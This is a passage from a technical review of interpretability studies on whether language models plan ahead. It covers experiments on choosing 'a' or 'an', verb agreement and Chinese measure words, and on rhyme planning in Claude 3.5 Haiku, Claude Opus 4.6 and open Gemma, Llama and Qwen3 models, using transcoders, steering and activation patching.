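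To test this on the whole dataset, the team identified such features automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either it raised the score of the planned noun (or its beginning) or the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly.

They then set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made "an" less likely in cases that needed it, and multiplying made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't improve the choice of article.

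A less interesting explanation for these results is that the vector an "accountant" feature adds to the residual stream happens to raise the score of "an" directly. If some other mechanism raised the scores of both articles whenever one is due, this small increase would be enough to select the right one. The team therefore repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the scores only directly. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them by five worsened the choice about as often as it improved it. Much of the original effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

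In another test, the team boosted planning features while models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the noun features don't promote articles by themselves. They may affect the article only where the sentence already calls for one.

### Why the effects appear almost only for "an"

Neither intervention changed much in the cases that needed "a". A simplified model with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Let s be the score of "an" minus the score of "a", and ignore all other tokens. The probability of "an" is then

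P(an) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose s starts at −2, because "a" is more common in English, and the planning features add some amount to it.

| Case | Added by planning features | P(correct article) | Intervention | P(correct article) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an" noun, model succeeds | +3 | 0.73 | set to zero | 0.12 |
| "an" noun, model fails | +1 | 0.27 | multiply by five | 0.95 |
| "a" noun, model succeeds | −1 | 0.95 | set to zero | 0.88 |

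The model defaults to "a", so removing a noun's planning features changes "an" to "a" when the noun needs "an" but makes little difference when it needs "a".

The circuits fit this explanation. When models correctly predicted "an", more of the total influence on the output went through planning features than when they failed. For "a", the difference was smaller and reversed. Even for "an", planning features did not carry a large share of the influence, probably because many features only establish that some article should come next. These experiments therefore support the claim that models plan when they write "an", but provide little evidence that they do so when they write "a".

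### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen also tested sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". To choose the verb, the model has to work out the subtraction before writing the result. The two smallest models failed on "is" and the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were always right. Unlike with articles, it is clear that the small models can work out the answer, because they gave the right number almost every time whichever verb the researchers supplied, even when this produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model was much less accurate after the wrong verb, and tended to write "1" after "is" even when the answer was another number.

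Features for the number 1 activated features that promote "is". Only in the "is" cases, zeroing the planning features generally made the correct verb less likely and multiplying them made it more likely. The direct effects alone were again weaker. Planning features were less common for larger numbers. The models may have fewer of them for those numbers, or the transcoders may have missed them.

The results were weaker for the Spanish articles *el* and *la*. Given a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles, the model should write *el* before *pulpo* (octopus). Recall for *la* improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and the interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. Some of these features responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 may not be very good at Spanish.

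Chinese nouns need a measure word before them that depends on the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread." In a test with ten sentences, the researchers weakened the planning features for one noun and added those for another. The weakest model switched to the new noun's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the best model did so in 52.2%. When the researchers allowed only direct effects, the intervention worked about half as well. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, which may explain why the direct effects weren't smaller.

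### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested article choice without transcoders, in 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". Claude Opus 4.1 generated questions that suggest one noun or the other, and they kept only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly. To steer from "eye" to "heart", they took the average activation near the end of the "heart" questions, subtracted the average for the "eye" questions and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token near the end of a new question, before the model began its answer.

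In all 23 models, steering made both the target noun and its article more frequent. For example, steering an "eye" question towards "heart" led to fewer answers with "an" and more with "a". The noun was harder to change than the article. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other produced it much less often than a question written for it did. Steering worked better on questions that either noun could answer, such as which large mammal is endangered (an elephant or a whale).

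These results don't necessarily contradict the failures of the small Qwen3 models, because the two studies measured different things. Maar and colleagues looked for any predictable shift in how often each article appears, whereas Hanna and Ameisen used recall, which measures whether the model gets the article right. Maar and colleagues' prompts also included one example answer with "a" and one with "an" before every question, while Hanna and Ameisen's included a single example.

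The steering test has a weakness, however. The two nouns in each pair need different articles, so the vector could promote "a" directly, and "heart" might then become more likely only because "eye" doesn't fit after "a". Maar and colleagues call this alternative *improvisation*, where the model chooses the function word without representing the answer.

The researchers checked for improvisation in a small experiment with Gemma 3 27B, using questions about how many keys are left after some are lost. On questions with the answer 3, steering towards 1 rarely worked. But for one prompt it made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the number other than through the verb. This is evidence that the model represented the answer, but it comes from few prompts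 and concerns verbs, so it doesn't rule out improvisation in the article experiment.

### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

A sceptic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit that spans several tokens. "An" would then be the first part of the goal, as "Los" is the first part of "Los Angeles", rather than context prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. This reply weakens the objection but isn't conclusive, because "there is 1" is also a fairly common sequence.

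Kim and Lee (2026) provide better evidence in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* by testing words that no training text could have contained. They first found a direction d in the models' token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it only on words like "apple" and "banana", where the first letter agrees with the sound, then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41 correctly in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model, so it tracks sound, not just spelling.

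They then created 500 artificial words as random vectors that statistically resemble those of real words. From each vector they removed its component along d and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z̃ + αd

Here z̃ is the vector without that component. They put the artificial word into a Chinese sentence and asked for an English translation. As α increased, all three models went from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The models can't have memorised a phrase for a word that never existed, so this is good evidence of a general rule. The preference for "a" at the lowest α was stronger than the preference for "an" at the highest, which fits the default in the simplified model above.

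In this test the model didn't have to predict the word, because it was already in the prompt. In a second experiment, Kim and Lee used ordinary Wikipedia text and trained a linear map to predict the word after the article from the activations just before the article. In late layers, the actual word was among the map's top five predictions in about 90% of cases. They used the map to translate the sound direction into the activations at this earlier position, then steered along it. At the best layers, steering reversed the choice of article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases in the three models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and in 86% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Similar steering worked in a French and an Italian model, though less often.

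Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model had correctly predicted both the article and the next word, so these rates apply to easily predictable text. Still, the rates show that even small models use the sound of an expected noun when they can predict it well. Kim and Lee did not identify the circuit that does this.

The sound direction also seems to have a narrow role. When the researchers asked the models directly whether an artificial word begins with a vowel or consonant sound, changing α affected the answers only weakly and inconsistently.

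### Why planning appears piecemeal

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for particular tasks and do not acquire one general planning mechanism. The circuits often have a similar structure, with features for a future word activating features for the word that must come before it. But the features for the earlier word differ between tasks, and a model can have them for articles without having anything comparable for rhymed couplets. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads carrying rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions.

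Hanna and Ameisen's proposed explanation is that planning is hard to learn. A model must represent the future word early enough and also learn what that word requires of the text before it. It first learns simpler ways of reducing the loss, such as always writing "a". A larger model has room for more of these specialised circuits, and it learns the ones for frequent and simple cases first. Articles appear in almost any English text, while couplets are rare.

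In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, many planning features were active when the model correctly wrote "an", but far fewer were active when it failed. Multiplying the active ones by five made "an" more likely, so the link from noun to article must already exist to some degree. The ability to activate the noun features strongly enough develops later, and models of this size often fail to do so. The smallest models had few active planning features whether or not they wrote "an" correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases.

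Some evidence suggests training data matters as well as size. Qwen3 models without instruction training were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-tuned versions, but much worse at choosing "is" in the subtraction sentences. They could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the text each version learned from, since the article task resembles ordinary pre-training text and instruction tuning emphasizes mathematics more. They did not test this by training models on different data.

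## Ending a line on a rhyme: the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments

The choice between "a" and "an" has to suit the word immediately after it. A rhyme is harder because the model has to write several words before the rhyming one, and some ways of starting the line make a rhyme impossible. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model also used in the line-breaking experiments, writes rhyming lines.

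The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first. If Haiku had begun it with "He gulped it down before it could", neither "rabbit" nor "habit" would have fitted.

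### Improvising or planning

One explanation is that Haiku improvises, writing a plausible line word by word and choosing a word that rhymes and makes sense only when it reaches the end. The other is that it plans, choosing one or more candidate rhymes before it starts the line and then writing towards one of them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model does not plan. They expected to find improvisation, with one path in the network making the last word fit the meaning and another making it rhyme.

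The finished couplet doesn't show whether the model planned the rhyme in advance, because improvisation could easily produce the same couplet. Suppose that after "starving", the meaning of the text adds 3 to the scores of "rabbit" and "dog", while a separate preference for the right sound adds 2 to "rabbit" and "habit". The totals are 5 for "rabbit", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "habit". If these were the only candidates, softmax would give "rabbit" a probability of 0.84, even though nothing in the network had represented "rabbit" before that point.

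### Tracing "rabbit" back to the newline

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the team computed an *attribution graph*, a map of how features influenced one another and the output on this one prompt. A cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features stood in for Haiku's feed-forward layers. The strength of a link from one feature to another is

A = a × w

where a is the activation of the first feature and w is the weight of the connection. The input to each feature is the sum of the links that lead into it, so the researchers could start at the output "rabbit" and work backwards through the largest contributions.

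"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports an important group of features at the newline, before the second line begins. The chain starts with features active at the token "it" in "grab it". These feed into features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which activate features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the last position before the rhyme, these word features feed into others that promote writing "rabbit".

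"Rabbit" has to match two words of the first line, and the full graph also contains features for words with the "ab" sound of "grab". Haiku therefore seems to combine several partial matches of sound. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe something similar in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. For rhymes with "bent", models use some features specific to that rhyme, but also features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The reviewers can't tell whether models combine such rough rules or whether transcoders split a single rule into pieces.

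The team computed a second graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. The same "rabbit" features appear there and promote features that are normally active before comparisons such as "like a". This suggests that the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it as well as the final word. The "rabbit" features probably do little to help predict "His", the token right after the newline, so they look like an example of what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching.

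### Changing the plan

An attribution graph describes the stand-in network, so the team tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They first changed features at the newline and measured the probability of the last word. Suppressing the features for planned words or rhyme sounds, or injecting different ones, strongly affected the choice of last word, which is evidence that Haiku plans ahead.

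If Haiku plans backward from the rhyme, changing the planned word should also change the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the transition in the middle of the line changed to one that suited "habit". They then let Haiku rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote a new line that ended sensibly in "habit". The researchers had not added "habit", which was already one of the candidates they had seen at the newline. Haiku had apparently represented both words at once and preferred one of them.

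The researchers also injected a feature for "green", which they had found as a planned word in a different poem. Haiku then wrote a line that led up to "green" and made sense, but no longer rhymed. This suggests that the rhyme constraint applies mainly when the model selects candidate words at the newline. A strong rhyme check on the last word should have prevented "green", but the steering may have overpowered such a check, so the experiment doesn't rule one out.

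In the most telling test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. This counts against the simpler explanation that the "green" feature just raises the score of the word "green" wherever it is active. If that were true, the intervention should work best right before the last word, where it can affect the output most directly. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, makes the related point that an effect found only next to the rhyme would be compatible with improvisation.

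Jacopin also notes that this test used a single poem and that the paper doesn't document how strong the steering was. A different steering strength might have produced effects at other positions too.

### How often this happens

To see whether the result extends beyond the carrot couplet, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once per poem, that would be about 35 of 50 lines, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 56% to 81% even if the lines were independent.

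Some of the published lines lead naturally to the new ending. After a first line about boxes of books, Haiku wrote that the stories "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". "Hop" and "bounce" would be odd choices if the model had settled on "rabbit" only at the end. In other lines, the new word barely fits. In a poem about a bot named Claude, for example, the bot "tried to be helpful and green". One line listed among the successes ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit". This suggests that the injected feature represents the animal as well as the word, but it also makes it less clear what the researchers counted as a success.

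Without any injection, the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or it may have planned with words for which the transcoder has no feature. The 70% figure can't settle which, because it measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers injected, not how often it makes its own.

### What the method can miss

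*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports that the Haiku transcoder leaves a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the stand-in's output exactly match the real model's. These terms can influence features, but the graph doesn't show what influenced them or what they mean. Part of the computation that leads to "rabbit" could run through them. Even a stand-in that matched every activation might compute them differently from Haiku.

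Attention is a separate problem. The plan is at the newline and the rhyme comes several tokens later, so attention heads have to carry the information across. Suppose a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 2, a later attention head gives the newline a weight of 0.5, and the rest of the connection multiplies the result by 3. The link then has a strength of

2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3

With an attention weight of 0.05, the strength would be only 0.3. The graph takes this weight as given, as do the transcoder circuits for "an".

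Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which they thought attention was not central, but it may be important in the couplet. The same "rabbit" features help to produce "like" at one position and "rabbit" at another, and the model has to avoid writing the rhyme before the end of the line. It may do so partly by changing how strongly later attention heads read from the newline, but the rhyme experiments did not isolate these changes.

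The interventions avoid some of these problems because they act on the real model. The researchers treat changes in Haiku's output as their best evidence, since their procedure guarantees some of the changes in intermediate features. But the interventions are coarse. The team usually changed whole groups of features together, tried several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Negative steering can also push a feature well below zero, which is more drastic than removing it. The results therefore show that the newline features can control the line, but don't measure how much Haiku relies on those features without intervention.

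The cases in the paper are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. One graph can show how Haiku got from "grab it" to "rabbit", but finding a general procedure for rhyming would require comparing many graphs.

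### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since repeated part of the study on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a method without transcoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. When they gave Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet, the descriptions at the newline repeatedly mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit".

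These descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers tested the plan by editing the description. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then converted both versions back into activations. They used the difference between the two as a steering vector, which they added only at the newline. When the steering was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at another layer, or that the reconstruction may have been too imprecise.

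The Opus 4.6 result makes it less likely that the plan at the newline is specific to Haiku or its transcoder. But the test used the same couplet, and Opus 4.6 is also a closed Anthropic model. Anthropic published the couplet in March 2025, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. A model that had memorized the second line could represent "rabbit" at the newline without working out a rhyme. Testing a couplet written after the model's training would avoid this problem.

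### What would follow if the result held generally

If models generally wrote rhymes this way, they would use the rhyme to select possible endings for a line, then write the line to lead to one of them. Next-token training would then have taught them to represent a goal in advance, as well as to choose likely words one at a time.

The second step may be more general than the first. Selecting "rabbit" and "habit" from the sound of "grab it" is specific to rhyme. But Haiku also wrote towards "green", which had nothing to do with the rhyme, so the second step seems to work with words that the first step didn't select. Haiku might therefore also use it when told to end a sentence on a particular word. The rhyme study didn't test this, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether rhymed verse, metre, paragraphs and code share any planning mechanism. They also doubt that a fixed set of features,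 one for each possible goal, could represent plans more complicated than a single final word.

How widely even the simple version occurs is disputed, since Jacopin could not find the newline plan in four small open models.

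## Whether open models plan their rhymes

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can test whether models with public weights also plan a rhyme at the newline, as Haiku did with "rabbit". Four studies from 2026 did this and reached different conclusions, ranging from planning in every model tested to no effect at the newline. Some models appear in more than one study, so much of the disagreement must come from what the researchers changed and measured.

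It is an open question whether a model uses the sound of the first line only just before the rhyming word, or early enough to choose words that lead up to it.

### Steering towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test, on the same 23 models as in their article experiment. They chose ten rhyme families, groups of words with the same ending sound, such as "-ight" or "-ake". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. They used 85 of each family's lines to compute steering vectors and the other 20 to test them. They built the vectors as before and added each one at a single token near the end of the first line.

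Gemma 2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme when steered about as often as they produced the natural rhyme when not steered. The steered rate was much lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering. In the most capable models, a single pair of example lines could be enough to create a working steering vector.

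Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the newline, where Haiku's plan was, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in their middle layers.

### A plan, or only a sound to match?

If steering at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme at the end of the second, this shows that the model uses the first line's sound, but not when it does so. Suppose the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and steering changes the activations at "brick" so that the model treats the word as if it ended in "-ain". This would have much the same effect as replacing "brick" with another word in the prompt. A model that plans would now plan for a word like "rain". But a model that writes its second line freely and looks back for the sound only at the end would also find "-ain" at "brick", and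 could also end on "rain".

The case for planning has to rest on the words in between. Steering does change them, as the golden light shows. To measure this, Maar and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with it, q, at each token of the second line. They used the KL divergence:

Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The measure is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The share of tokens with a value above 1 was generally higher in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. But steering might change the line's wording without making the new rhyme any easier to reach.

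### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues designed another test for this problem. After the "brick" line, the model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model to continue "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer contains a line to rhyme with. If the model still chooses "-ick" words unusually often, the remaining words must make them more likely.

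"Unusually often" needs a baseline, because some rhyme families are common at the end of any line. The researchers used the average rate at which the regenerated word fell into one of the other families. Invented numbers for three families show how this works:

| Line originally written to rhyme with | New word in "-ight" | New word in "-ake" | New word in "-ow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ight" | 30% | 4% | 6% |
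| "-ake" | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| "-ow" | 11% | 3% | 20% |

On average, the original rhyme family returns in 22% of cases, and each of the other families appears in 7%. Words ending in "-ight" are common throughout this example, but they raise both averages, so they don't produce the gap by themselves.

In all 23 models, the original rhyme family returned more often than this baseline. Steered lines also led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the natural one. So steering changes more of the line than its last word.

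This is evidence against pure improvisation, but the topic of the lines could explain part of it. Both lines of a couplet about the moon are fairly likely to end in "-ight" words such as "light" or "night", even if the model never prepared a rhyme. The baseline doesn't remove this effect, because lines for the other rhyme families may have other topics. The steered lines are better evidence, since the first line keeps its topic while the target rhyme changes. However, the vector for "-ight" is an average over lines that end in words like "light" and "bright", so it may carry some of their meaning along with their sound. The team replaced training lines where too many ended in the same word, which reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

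The test also doesn't show how early the preparation starts. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, but the model may have selected "light" only when it wrote "bathed". A model that prepares only the final phrase would pass the test, and so would one that plans from the newline. Deleting more than the last word and checking how far back the line still favours the rhyme would help distinguish the two.

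### Qwen3 looks back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyme in the Qwen3 models with the same transcoders they had used for "a" and "an". They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. The figure rises to about 80% when it includes rhymes that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

They then traced how the larger models produced their rhymes. One couplet reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model starts the second line with little sign of planning. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where features for the "-ayed" sound are active. The heads copy this information into the second line, where it stays active until the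 model writes "laid". Other features then end the line.

The team tested the parts of this circuit on couplets the models had rhymed correctly:

- Strengthening the near-end features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words too soon. Sometimes the rhymes piled up, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- Weakening the near-end features reduced rhyming accuracy from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model. The lines stayed fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply damaged the model.
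- Weakening the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect, apparently because the attention heads could no longer find the right place to read from.
- Diverting the attention of just five heads away from the end of the first line also hurt rhyming, though less.

The last result also addresses attention, which attribution graphs do not explain. The researchers changed the near-end features, the proposed cause, and identified heads whose attention changed as a result.

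A model that retrieves the rhyme sound late can do little planning from the newline. Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning directly. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting rhymes that match only the vowel. The words before the rhyme also changed more than they would from random sampling alone.

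To test whether the new words helped set up the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the model complete each under steering. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from it, but it did so about equally often from both lines. Without steering, the model still ended the steered line on the old rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the changed wording suited the old rhyme well enough.

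Results for the larger models were slightly in the direction that planning would predict. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few couplets in which a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and had adapted the preceding words to fit it. The researchers are tentative about this local planning, which seems to cover a short phrase rather than a whole line.

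Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, and in their regeneration test the lines made the rhyme more likely. The two results can both be right. The regeneration test removes the first line and the steering, so only the remaining words can make a rhyme more likely, and even a slight effect may be visible. When steering is already pushing the model towards the rhyme, the same slight effect may not change which word the model produces. If so, Qwen3's lines do make their rhymes more likely, but not by enough to help the model much in reaching them. Topic effects could also account for some of the increase.

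### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

A small experiment by Maar and colleagues provides better evidence that a represented rhyme can affect earlier words. They steered Gemma 2 9B at the newline and looked for points in the second line where this strongly changed the next word. After "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model preferred "every trick", while the model steered towards "-ain" preferred "sun and rain".

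Subtracting the score of "every" from the score of "sun" gives −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. The researchers then turned the steering off and replaced the output of only two attention heads with their output from the steered run. The difference rose to 4.61. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recovered is therefore

(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 7.21 / 8.08 ≈ 89%

In three other couplets, the heads recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. Feed-forward layers after them turn the information into particular words.

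"Sun" comes three words before the end of the line and doesn't rhyme with anything relevant, but it prepares for "rain" because "sun and rain" is a natural phrase. In this case, information about the rhyme changes an earlier word, an effect that measuring only the final rhyme could not show. The evidence is limited to four couplets, at points the researchers selected because steering had a large effect there. It is unclear how often the two heads do this in other lines.

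The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they contribute much to the prediction only at certain points, usually towards the end. Gemma 2 9B resembles Qwen3 in this respect, even though newline steering works in only one of them.

### When the rhyme moves to the newline

Ma and Rui asked where models store information about a rhyme as they run, and whether that information moves. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

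They first trained linear probes to predict a couplet's rhyme word from the activations at the newline, about eight tokens earlier on average. As a control, they trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, and these did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The newline probes did far better, and in the largest models they also beat probes at the next few tokens. In Gemma 3, the largest accuracy gap between the newline and the token after it grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama models showed no clear gap.

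The control shows that models don't represent the word eight tokens ahead at every position. It can't show that the newline represents a future word, because the first line already narrows down how that word will sound. A probe could often predict "night" even if the newline stored only the sound of "fright". Ma and Rui similarly warn that the newline may collect information from the rhyming word without the model ever using it later.

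They therefore turned to patching. They took pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear", and copied activations from the second into a run on the first. Then they counted how often the couplet ended in a rhyme for "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". In a first version, they patched all layers at one token:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
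|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Newline patching never succeeded more than 7% of the time in any of the other ten models. Yet the newline probes had worked well in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models. The information was there, but the output didn't depend on it, as with h₂ in the toy model at the start.

Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma 3 27B differs. Changing the last word was highly effective in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect at the newline rose at the same point and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. Each rate comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from 48% to 78%. A larger check with steering vectors produced the same pattern, with newline rates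 of 85% to 95% between layers 30 and 40.

The handoff depends on a few attention heads. The researchers picked the heads that attended most strongly from the newline to the last word. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, but patching the top five together produced the new rhyme in 46% of cases. In a stricter version, they let only the change at the last word reach the newline, and only through these five heads. The rate was then 57%, about 90% of the 63% peak. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of lines, but it points to a small set of components. These heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline, whereas the two heads in Gemma 2 9B carry it from the end of the first line into the second.

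### What the newline contains

The model may store only the rhyme's sound at the newline. It would then attend to the newline instead of to "fright" when producing the rhyming word, without having chosen that word in advance. Patching from one rhyme to another can't distinguish this from a plan. The evidence in Haiku was stronger because the features at the newline represented particular words.

Maar and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the Haiku one. They gave a model a first line ending in "tight" and steered at the newline towards either "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so steering towards the sound alone wouldn't favour either. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The newline therefore seems to carry something more specific than a sound, at least in the larger model. But the published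 result uses one test line, and the steering vectors came from only a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. The vectors may have steered the model towards darkness or brightness as a topic, which then made the matching word more likely.

A feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" gives a further hint of planning, because it also responds to the newline after a first line that ends in such a word. It doesn't respond to the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is needed. The equivalent feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to the newline in this way, and newline steering doesn't work in that model either.

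Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't need the newline to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to it, the model still rhymed and still wrote lines that favoured the rhyme. Blocking attention to only the last word had the same result, but blocking both seriously impaired its rhyming. The model therefore has two usable sources for the rhyme, much as the toy model's h₂ and h₃ were copies of each other. This qualifies Ma and Rui's description of the newline as the primary source in later layers, because the model can still rhyme without access to the newline, even though changing it can redirect the rhyme.

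Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their experiments leave open whether the newline shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. Their prompts also contained the first few words of the second line, which the model could not change. But their pairs of lines have an advantage over Maar and colleagues' steering vectors because they contrast words that are close in meaning but different in sound, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". Combining such pairs with the regeneration test would show much more clearly whether a line prepares for its rhyme or just stays on topic.

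### An effect right before the rhyme

The result that casts the most doubt on rhyme planning comes from the smallest models. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) applied Anthropic's method to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using cross-layer transcoders. In one prompt, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth, "And found a hidden passage", lacks only its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme, injected a feature for "around" at one token position at a time and measured the probability that "around" would come next.

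This probability stayed near 5 in 100 million at every position except the final token of the prompt, where it jumped to 46%. A graph of these values has a single sharp peak, like Anthropic's graph for Haiku, and the first version of the paper called the final token the planning site. But Haiku's peak was at the newline, several words before the rhyme. A July 2026 correction withdraws the claim to have replicated the planning site. It reports that later experiments, including a version in which the model wrote the whole line, found no causal effect at the newline in these models.

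If an intervention has an effect only at the final token before the rhyme, the result is consistent with improvisation, where the model picks the rhyme only when it reaches it. This setup can't show backward planning, where the model chooses earlier words to lead to the rhyme, because no words remain between the intervention and the rhyme.

Even this effect was rare. Jacopin tested 136 combinations of prompt and injected feature in Gemma 2 2B, and in 70% of them the final token was the best place to intervene. But the injected word reached a probability of 10% in only 9 combinations, and in 98 it stayed below one in a million, so the 70% figure is mostly a comparison of tiny changes. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4 of 47 combinations reached 10%.

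Jacopin also tried six methods on Gemma 2 2B that didn't start from a catalogue of rhyme features, including contrastive steering and patching, and none produced the target word. Jacopin concludes that, of the methods tested, only steering with suitable transcoder features can reveal the planning circuit. That conclusion doesn't extend to rhyming in general, because Ma and Rui redirected rhymes in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 59% of cases using ordinary patching. They patched the last word of the first line, while Jacopin targeted the final token of the prompt. Jacopin attributes the six failures to not suppressing the natural rhyme first, and to counting an attempt as a success only when the target became the most likely word.

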